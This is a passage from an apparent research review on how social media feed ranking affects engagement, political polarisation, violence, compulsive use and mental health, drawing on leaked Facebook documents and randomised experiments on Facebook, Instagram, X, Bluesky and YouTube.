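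The weight on emoji reactions became the best-known detail. Merrill and Oremus (2021) trace its history in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post report on the same documents. Facebook cut every reaction from 5 points to 4 in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The company cut every reaction to 1.5 points in 2020, and that September it set anger at zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and they were as active on Facebook as before.

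Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's story misled readers into thinking Facebook had singled out anger, when all five new emojis had the same weight. The volumes in the Post's report support this objection. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At 5 points each, angry reactions would have contributed about 2 billion points and love reactions 55 billion. Angry reactions can't have driven the feed as a whole, but they could greatly raise the ranking of particular posts. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report on the effects of the new ranking. That report found that angry reactions dominated many pages and that Fox News drew the most.

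To improve what users saw, Facebook's integrity team wanted to stop boosting posts that were likely to be reshared many times in a chain. The company did so for civic and health topics in spring 2020. After a briefing on extending the change, the team's leader wrote that Zuckerberg would not launch it if it substantially reduced "meaningful social interactions", the measure Facebook had introduced to stand for users' well-being.

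### Asking users about their own feeds

The leaked documents give one company's view of itself, and a critic selected them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the premise independently in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order, without knowing which tweets came from which set, and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

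Overall, users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. For political tweets, however, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 SD lower. Users also judged that authors expressed 0.75 SD more anger in the algorithm's political tweets than in the chronological ones, and felt 0.37 SD more anger themselves when reading them.

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. So for politics, at least, the ranking held attention with tweets that people said they wanted less. For the feed as a whole, the audit gives the premise little support, because the ranking did slightly better than the chronological baseline. That baseline is easy to beat, though, since nobody would carefully choose the newest ten tweets either.

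Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had most wanted, out of that person's twenty or so. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

The audit is a snapshot of the top of the feed, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. The third feed was also drawn from only twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so it may have lacked the civil posts from opponents that some people would have welcomed.

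### Hiding toxic posts

If toxic posts hold attention, removing them should lower engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* with 742 people, most of whom they recruited through Twitter advertisements. Each installed an extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in a desktop browser. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group, without notifying them. It hid text if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten people would call it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Over six weeks it hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, which cut the average toxicity of what the group saw by 73%.

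An index of engagement, combining time, clicks, posts and advertisements seen, fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms. That is a small effect, but on Facebook people spent 9.2% less time (1.3 minutes a day) and saw 27% fewer advertisements. They spent 1.8 minutes a day more on sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

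Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that engagement can't show whether the extension made the product worse and users went elsewhere for what they had lost, as someone who trusts revealed preference would conclude. A person may dislike toxic posts and still be unable to resist reading the comments. To measure engagement separately from what people like, the researchers showed 4,120 people in an online survey sets of posts that varied in toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18% relative increase. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts later. There were signs that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that reading it made them worse off. They didn't want more for a post that was merely profane, and they found it more entertaining than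 the clean version.

"Toxic" covers both material that people click on but dislike and material that they click on and enjoy. A platform that removed all of it would also remove the swearing that some people enjoy.

Differences between the interventions may explain why these results seem to conflict with Facebook's finding that activity held steady when it stopped counting angry reactions. Facebook changed its ranking, so other posts moved up. The extension removed posts from feeds that had already been ranked, and the platforms' algorithms did not adjust. Most of the loss in engagement may come from removing posts without choosing good replacements. An eight-week trial with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller network, is consistent with this explanation. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed that down-ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced exposure to toxic content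 and preserved people's enjoyment.

### The case for trusting behaviour

People keep returning to ranked feeds. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", in which a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" and wrote that usage drops at once wherever the company turns it off. The employee also saw a drawback that usage figures would not show. Because ranking hides dull posts from distant acquaintances, users accept almost anyone as a friend, and then share less that is personal.

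Moehring and colleagues point out that a chronological feed, the alternative critics often propose, rewards whoever posts most often and so encourages spam. They also regard a long comment, a purchase or a completed survey as better evidence of what someone wants than a passive scroll or a quick like. Facebook's experience suggests caution about long comments, because people also write them when they are angry.

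Companies have a commercial reason to care about satisfaction. "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," an employee said in a Facebook training video. Platforms run surveys, offer "not interested" buttons and track whether users return over months. This helps in the two-preference model because the reflective self decides whether to visit, even when it doesn't decide whether to keep scrolling. Long sessions combined with fewer visits would be a sign of trouble. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest comparing the time people want to spend with the time they do spend, and checking whether satisfaction keeps rising as a session gets longer or starts to fall. They show that if nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything is of similar value, maximising engagement is nearly the best policy for users.

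Retention is an imperfect test of what people want, because people also return to a service when their friends or customers are there, and some return because they can't stop. Cristiana Firullo, a researcher at Cornell University, believes that platforms want happy users. But in an interview, *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025), she describes how Instagram kept showing her videos about food and exercise when she had an eating disorder. The system couldn't distinguish her obsessive attention from enjoyment.

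What people say they want is also an imperfect standard. Companies collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so they can't easily use those answers to rank billions of items. Respondents may also describe the person they would like to be. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a philosophical choice as much as an empirical finding. Someone who says they want documentaries but watches gossip after a hard day may be weak-willed, or may have found a good way to rest. Milli and colleagues' third feed shows that considered choices can be good for the reader's peace of mind but leave hostility towards opponents unchanged.

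### What creators learn to make

The weights in a platform's ranking formula also affect what people write. If someone posts a guide to the local bus timetable and sees an argument about bicycles reach a larger audience, their next post may be about who is to blame for late buses instead of another guide. The platform then has more arguments and fewer guides to rank, even though its formula hasn't changed.

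In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official about a post entitled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while news videos and articles about animals struggled to find an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", Hagey and Horwitz report. According to an internal Facebook memo that November, links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and a check of 13 other popular publishers and sites showed that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

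Political parties gave similar accounts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack opponents so harshly, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to suit the platform.

These complaints come from people with an interest in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, which gave it a reason to blame the change, and any party that had turned nasty had a reason to blame an algorithm. Nobody has published a comparison with similar parties that the change did not affect. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after autumn 2017, but the clashes over Catalan independence just before then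 may have contributed. Still, the complaints came from several countries and from organisations with little else in common, and Facebook's data scientists believed them.

Companies can change the incentive. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that in November 2026 X added labels for posts that fish for replies. X says predicted replies to a labelled post no longer count towards its rank, but Mick, who reads each release of the code, could not confirm that the rule was already active.

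Creator incentives also affect how to read the Twitter audit. Its chronological tweets came from people who had spent years learning what the ranked feed rewards, and users had found some of these people through the ranking. Milli and colleagues note that the algorithm's long-run effect on the tone of tweets may therefore be larger than the gap they measured. The effect can also spread beyond the platform, because a party that has learned to attack its opponents to gain reach may do the same on television and in parliament, where people who have never used Facebook will hear it.

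## Feed ranking, political hostility and violence

In early 2023, Twitter's ranked feed showed people angrier political posts than a chronological feed would have, and users said they wanted those posts less. This doesn't by itself show that the posts changed anyone, since a reader can scroll past an insult, or enjoy it, and keep the same views. To find out, researchers have to alter people's feeds and measure the effects on them.

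Researchers have measured several political outcomes, and feeds seem to affect some but not others. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. It is usually measured with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees, so a Democrat who gives Democrats 75 degrees and Republicans 20 has a gap of 55. Policy opinion is someone's view on an issue such as immigration or the war in Ukraine. Partisanship is the party they identify with. Extremism means support for violence or for ideas far outside ordinary party politics. Two people who agree on nearly every policy can still loathe each other's party, and a voter can come to support stricter border controls without disliking Democrats any more than before.

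### The 2020 Meta studies

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and a group of outside academics ran a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and the company could not block publication. But Meta helped shape the questions. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, who called the studies rigorous but said that "Meta set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

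In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These people spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook, the uncivil content in their feeds fell by almost half, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their affective polarisation, issue polarisation and political knowledge did not differ significantly from those of people who kept the ranked feed.

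Other experiments in the series also had no detectable effect on polarisation. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. In another, reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), they removed political advertisements for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users during the six weeks before the election.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea that people become more partisan in "echo chambers", where they mostly hear from those who agree with them. Among American adults on Facebook, the median user got 50.4% of their feed from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters. For three months the researchers pushed such posts down the feeds of about half of 23,377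 volunteers, which reduced the posts' share from 53.7% to 36.2%. These volunteers also saw less uncivil content, but none of eight political attitudes changed measurably. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD on all eight, and the test for affective polarisation was sensitive enough to detect an effect of about 0.02 SD.

One possible reason is that these feeds contained little politics to begin with, as political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw. People could also find partisan material elsewhere. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, suggests in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that people who find their feed less engaging may watch cable television or visit other forums instead.

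In the experiments, changing the feeds of individual American adults for up to three months in autumn 2020, after most of them had used the platforms for years, did not change how they felt about the other party. Meta drew a broader conclusion than this supports. Clegg (2023), the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that there was little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful affective polarisation.

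### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta was also changing the ranked feed while the researchers studied it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. Because of these measures, the comparison group did not have Facebook's ordinary ranking.

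Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of that gap. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the periods don't match exactly and the teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

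The details of only some of the measures are public. Jackson (2024) describes twelve of them in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, using a leaked congressional memo that he helped to write. Facebook demoted posts in proportion to its software's estimate of how likely they were to be hate speech or incitement, demoted publishers with low scores for news quality, and stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old. It withdrew several measures in late November or December, while the experiment was still running, and reinstated them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

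This criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from unreliable news. It matters less for the polarisation result, because Guess and colleagues still assigned people at random and the two feeds still differed greatly. But if the measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, they also made it more like the chronological one, and a real effect on hostility would have been harder to detect. Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their results and say they had warned against simple readings.

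Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the Instagram experiment took place before the app moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok. The 2020 result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of Instagram's present feed.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content, and the effects of these changes could have cancelled out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features,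 including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. It flagged posts with at least four of these features. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

Both experiments lasted ten days. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in the other. Compared with control groups, exposure to these posts fell by 91% in the first and rose by 23% in the second. The day after the experiments ended, people who had seen fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise (the 95% intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from −4.79 to −0.17), but chance is a less likely explanation because the two differences were of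 similar size and in opposite directions.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these effects to about three years of change in American attitudes at the average rate of recent decades. Nobody measured whether the effects lasted longer than a day. Changes in emotion were short-lived. Anger differed by about 5 points on a 100-point scale in surveys placed inside the feed, but the emotions people recalled at the end of the study did not differ significantly.

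These results show that hostile posts can make people colder towards their opponents, but not how much of that hostility X's ranking causes. The extension changed how many hostile posts people saw within a ranked feed, and nobody in the study had a chronological one. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement would favour them. Among political posts, however, the flagged ones got no more engagement than moderate ones. The participants all had at least some politics in their feeds and had agreed to use X in a desktop browser.

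### Turning ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared X's ranked feed with its chronological one. They worked without X's cooperation, which was possible because users could already choose between the two. Of the 4,965 American users in their main sample, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. In the summer of 2023 the researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some users therefore turned ranking on, others turned it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

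| Outcome | Effect of turning ranking on | Effect of turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of opinions on policy and current news | 0.12 SD to the right | 0.02 SD to the right, not significant |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 percentage points | −1.0, not significant |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 percentage points | −0.8, not significant |
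| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 percentage points | +0.2, not significant |
| Index of partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

Turning on X's ranking moved the opinion index 0.12 SD to the right, but turning it off barely moved the index. Neither switch changed partisanship (how strongly people identified with the Republicans) or affective polarisation (how much they disliked the other party). The rightward shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

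The content of the feeds helps to explain why opinions moved to the right. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in the ranked feed and in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common. A platform with different rules or a different mix of users could move opinions to the left, or not move them at all.

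The accounts people follow probably explain much of why turning ranking on has a different effect from turning it off. Suppose Maria has a chronological feed and follows no political activists. She turns on ranking, which shows her posts from activists she has never heard of, and she follows two of them. If she later goes back to the chronological feed, she will still see posts from those two. Now suppose Tom has used the ranked feed for five years and has followed a dozen activists he found through it. If an experiment switches him to a chronological feed, he will still follow all of them.

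The data fit this account. People who turned ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while people who turned it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had turned ranking on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting.

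The asymmetry might also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed were not typical users. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences they did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control.

This affects how to interpret the Meta studies because their participants, like Tom, had mostly used ranked feeds for years. Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal documents, made a similar objection when the studies appeared, saying that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined very large groups that would have filled a chronological feed too (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The null result could therefore mean that ranking never influenced these people's opinions, or that it had already influenced them through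 the friends, pages and groups it led them to. Closing an account removes the followed sources as well as the ranking, which Gauthier and colleagues suggest may be why an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook in 2018 did reduce polarisation.

The argument is much weaker for hostility between parties. Turning ranking on did not increase affective polarisation on X either, so the asymmetry gives no reason to think that the Meta studies missed such an effect. Nyhan and colleagues also found no sign that their results varied with how long people had been on Facebook. X is far more political than Facebook (nearly half of the posts in the chronological feeds were political), so the effects on opinion found there may not carry over.

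### Longer trials of alternative feeds

In the *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a team tested whether better-designed feeds could reduce hostility over a longer period. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They analysed 9,386 people, whom they had randomly assigned either to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives:

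- moving up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning;
- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model judged valuable to both sides;
- adding relevant posts from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings.

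Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between participants' feeling-thermometer ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with roughly two and a half years of the long-term increase in American polarisation. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The versions that added news or ranked insults lower had the largest effects, of about 0.04 SD. Neither empathy between groups nor support for partisan violence changed significantly.

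With ten main outcomes, a result just past the usual threshold for statistical significance could be due to chance, but all five alternative feeds moved polarisation in the same direction, which makes that less likely. The extension did not work on phones, where most social media use happens. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although those who dropped out resembled those who stayed. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 19 more on X, so the commercial cost of these feeds would probably be small.

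Piccardi and colleagues found a similar-sized effect in one week. If the benefits of a calmer feed built up steadily, six months should have produced a much larger effect. The comparison is rough because the two teams changed different things, but it does not support the idea that small effects on individuals keep growing. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed the feed for everyone, because friends would share calmer posts and creators would have less reason to provoke. An experiment that changes the feeds of scattered individuals cannot test this.

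The Bluesky trial, led by the psychologist William Brady, tested a feed that pushed down toxic posts and gave another group a feed built to maximise engagement. Northwestern University reports that the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the 2024 election, and nearly 80% more after it. People with the engagement feed came to see their own network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently from the other groups.

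They also underestimated how tolerant others in their network were of toxic posts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Brady suggests in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that toxic posts often start visible arguments, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. So a feed can make people misjudge public opinion in more than one direction. Bluesky's users lean left, and the results may differ on a more politically mixed platform.

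### YouTube and radicalisation

Critics have feared that YouTube's successive recommendations lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" from ordinary videos to extremist ones. Testing this requires separating the recommender's effect from viewers' own preferences. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) did this with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. The accounts first copied the viewing histories of real people. Some then kept copying those people's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had, and the difference was greatest for heavy viewers of partisan videos.

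Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group of people, most of whom already had high racial or gender resentment. They often subscribed to these channels or followed links from other sites, and non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for them. Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy opinions, at least in the short term.

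This is fairly good evidence against rabbit holes as a common experience on YouTube. But the company changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce the spread of borderline material, and the real-world data come from after that change, so they can't show whether the earlier system radicalised people. YouTube also still hosts extremist channels and delivers their videos to people who want to watch them.

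### From posts to attacks

Violence is too rare and too serious to study through experiments on volunteers, so the best evidence comes from natural experiments in Germany and Russia.

Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany during and after the refugee arrivals of 2015. They counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, and estimated each municipality's Facebook use from the local following of Nutella's German page. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose more in municipalities with heavier Facebook use than in similar ones with lighter use.

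That pattern could have arisen simply because some places reacted more strongly to the news. To test this, Müller and Schwarz looked at internet and Facebook outages, which cut people off from posts but don't remove their anger about refugees. During outages, the link between Facebook use and attacks disappeared. This is good evidence that social media helped turn existing hostility into violence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because an outage also cuts off groups, private messages and event pages.

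In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues examined how the spread of VK, a Russian network similar to Facebook, affected hate crimes in Russian cities. VK's first users included its founder's fellow students at a university in St Petersburg, which gave it a head start in their home cities. The researchers used this head start to measure VK's effect because it had nothing to do with local prejudice. Wider use of VK led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that VK helped like-minded people find one another and coordinate, as a social network can do even without a ranked feed.

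The most direct accusation that feed ranking contributed to violence concerns Myanmar. From August 2017, a campaign of killings, rape and arson by the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The UN's fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective, but said that the extent to which posts had led to violence needed an independent investigation. Facebook conceded that year that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

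Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went further, concluding from leaked company documents and interviews with Rohingya refugees that Meta's algorithms had actively amplified anti-Rohingya content and that the company had substantially contributed to the abuses. This is serious evidence that recommendations exposed more people to hatred. But neither investigation could estimate how many attacks would have happened without ranking. The army carried out much of the violence, spread its own propaganda on Facebook, and had persecuted the Rohingya for decades. Facebook also had very few moderators who understood Burmese, so weak moderation may have mattered as much as ranking.

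### Small averages, rare violence and long-term change

A small average effect on hostility could still matter for violence. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve and only people more than 3 SD above the average, about 1,350 in every million, are at risk of attacking someone. If a feed made everyone 0.03 SD more hostile, that number would rise by about 10%, to 1,490. An experiment with 20,000 people would include about 27 people in that range, too few to detect a 10% increase. The average would also rise by 0.03 SD if the feed made 1% of users 3 SD more hostile and didn't affect the rest.

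These calculations show what the experiments could miss, but they aren't evidence that feeds cause violence. People who score high on a survey of hostility may not be the ones who attack refugees, and Stray and colleagues note that some scholars find little connection between affective polarisation and support for political violence.

Small effects in short experiments may understate social media's effect on a whole country over many years. Cunningham argues this in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, drawing on his experience as an economist and data scientist at Facebook and Twitter. The Meta experiments changed affective polarisation by less than 0.03 SD, while it grew by 1.1 SD in the United States over 40 years. But the experiments altered only part of one person's exposure, on one platform and for a short time, and did not change what that person's friends and family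 saw. Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times as large. That would allow an effect of up to 0.3 to 0.6 SD, between a quarter and a little over half of the increase. He also says that the results are consistent with social media having caused the whole increase, which would require a total effect about 37 times as large as the experiments found.

He nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise. Partisan cable television and talk radio spread much of the same material, and other countries have not had a similar increase. (Stray and colleagues write that polarisation has grown in other countries too, so the strength of this comparison depends on the countries and measures chosen.) Much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, though they could have felt the effects indirectly if politicians and broadcasters became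 more aggressive to suit the feeds. American polarisation had also been growing for 20 years before social media existed.

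## Compulsive use and mental health

Platforms may harm their users as well as public life, by taking more of their time than they want to give or by making them anxious and depressed. These are separate claims, because someone can waste two hours a day on videos and stay cheerful, while someone else can feel miserable after ten minutes of looking at classmates' holiday photos.

### Heavy use, habit and addiction

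People use the word "addiction" for at least four conditions, which need different tests.

| Condition | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Spending many hours on a product | Record the time on the person's phone |
| Habit | Use today increases use later | Pay people to cut down, stop paying, and see whether their use stays lower |
| Self-control problem | Planning to use less and failing | Offer a tool that enforces limits people set for themselves, and see whether they use it and would pay for it |
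| Clinical addiction | Persistent use despite harmful consequences, with difficulty stopping | Have a clinician assess control, distress and damage to daily life |

Time spent on social media is, by itself, a poor guide to harm. In a 2022 survey of more than 270,000 pupils aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries, those who used social media for seven or more hours a day were more likely than light users to give their lives very low scores, but also more likely to give them a perfect 10 (World Happiness Report, 2026). This pattern was clearest among boys.

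Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, follow other economists in defining addiction as a habit combined with a self-control problem. A habit alone need not be harmful, since exercise can also be a habit.

The DSM-5, the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not list social media addiction. Many researchers instead study "problematic use", which *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) defines as compulsive use that leads to "distress or impairment". New York University's Stern School of Business cites an estimate that 10% of adolescents have this problem, or nearly 4 million in the United States.

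### How much use comes from self-control problems

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements to test for habit and self-control problems. An Android app recorded each person's time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group still spent 12 fewer minutes a day on the apps than the control group.

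One experiment tested for self-control problems by letting a random group set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people could not easily cancel a limit in a weak moment. The feature was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. Participants would pay $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three more weeks, which suggests that some were not sure they could limit their use without it.

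The researchers then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

The 48-minute fall is an estimate, not a direct observation, and it is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced. It also includes time on web browsers, which people use for much besides social media. But the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted their sample to resemble the American population, and short-video feeds have spread widely since 2020. If the estimate is roughly right, the premise that feeds give people something other than what they would choose on reflection was true of about a third of these adults' use, but not of the rest.

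Allcott and colleagues value the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to those users, so people can overuse a product and still gain from it overall.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, then at one group of colleges after another, and to the general public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this staggered rollout as a natural experiment. They combined the dates on which 775 colleges gained access with 17 rounds of a national student health survey, and compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just gained Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. For example, if poor mental health had risen by 3 points at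 the first group and 1 point at the second (invented numbers), the estimated effect would have been 2 points.

Facebook's arrival worsened students' scores on a mental health index by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The researchers estimate that this is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%.

The effect grew with exposure over the two and a half years the data covered. It was stronger among students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook made it easier for students to compare their lives unfavourably with other people's.

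Because whole colleges gained access together, the estimate includes effects that spread between friends. The researchers also calculated that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students over two decades, though they describe the assumptions behind this figure as relatively strong. Facebook had no news feed while colleges were gaining access, so ranking designed to hold attention can't have caused the harm. The result is better evidence about online social networks in general than about feeds.

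### Taking people off the platforms

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on leaving social media, which was part of the Meta 2020 election project. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. They paid a random 27% to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and the rest to stay away for only the first week. Since everyone took a break, the six-week group had less reason to report feeling better merely because they expected a break to help.

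Deactivating Facebook improved an index of users' happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations (SD), and deactivating Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result lost statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the large number of outcomes in the project. By comparison, psychological treatments in one review improved emotional state by 0.27 SD on average, and a different index of young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022.

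Participants who left Facebook used most of the freed time for other phone apps, and those who left Instagram used all of it that way. The Instagram experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps, and provides little evidence about the effect of spending that time with friends instead. The participants were adults, and each left while most of their friends stayed. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25 and the Facebook effect mainly from people over 35.

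The self-control experiment gave similar results. People who were paid to cut down improved by 0.09 SD on a broad index of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

Reviews that pool smaller trials report larger effects. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 articles covering 5,544 people and found an average improvement of 0.17 SD, which it described as "only weak support" for restricting use. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a June 2026 review of 35 experiments with 7,160 people, found improvements of 0.22 SD for depression, 0.19 for anxiety and 0.36 for well-being. It also estimates that a short-term reduction in use worldwide could relieve 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. This estimate extrapolates a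 long way from trials that mostly lasted one to three weeks and mostly recruited people of college age.

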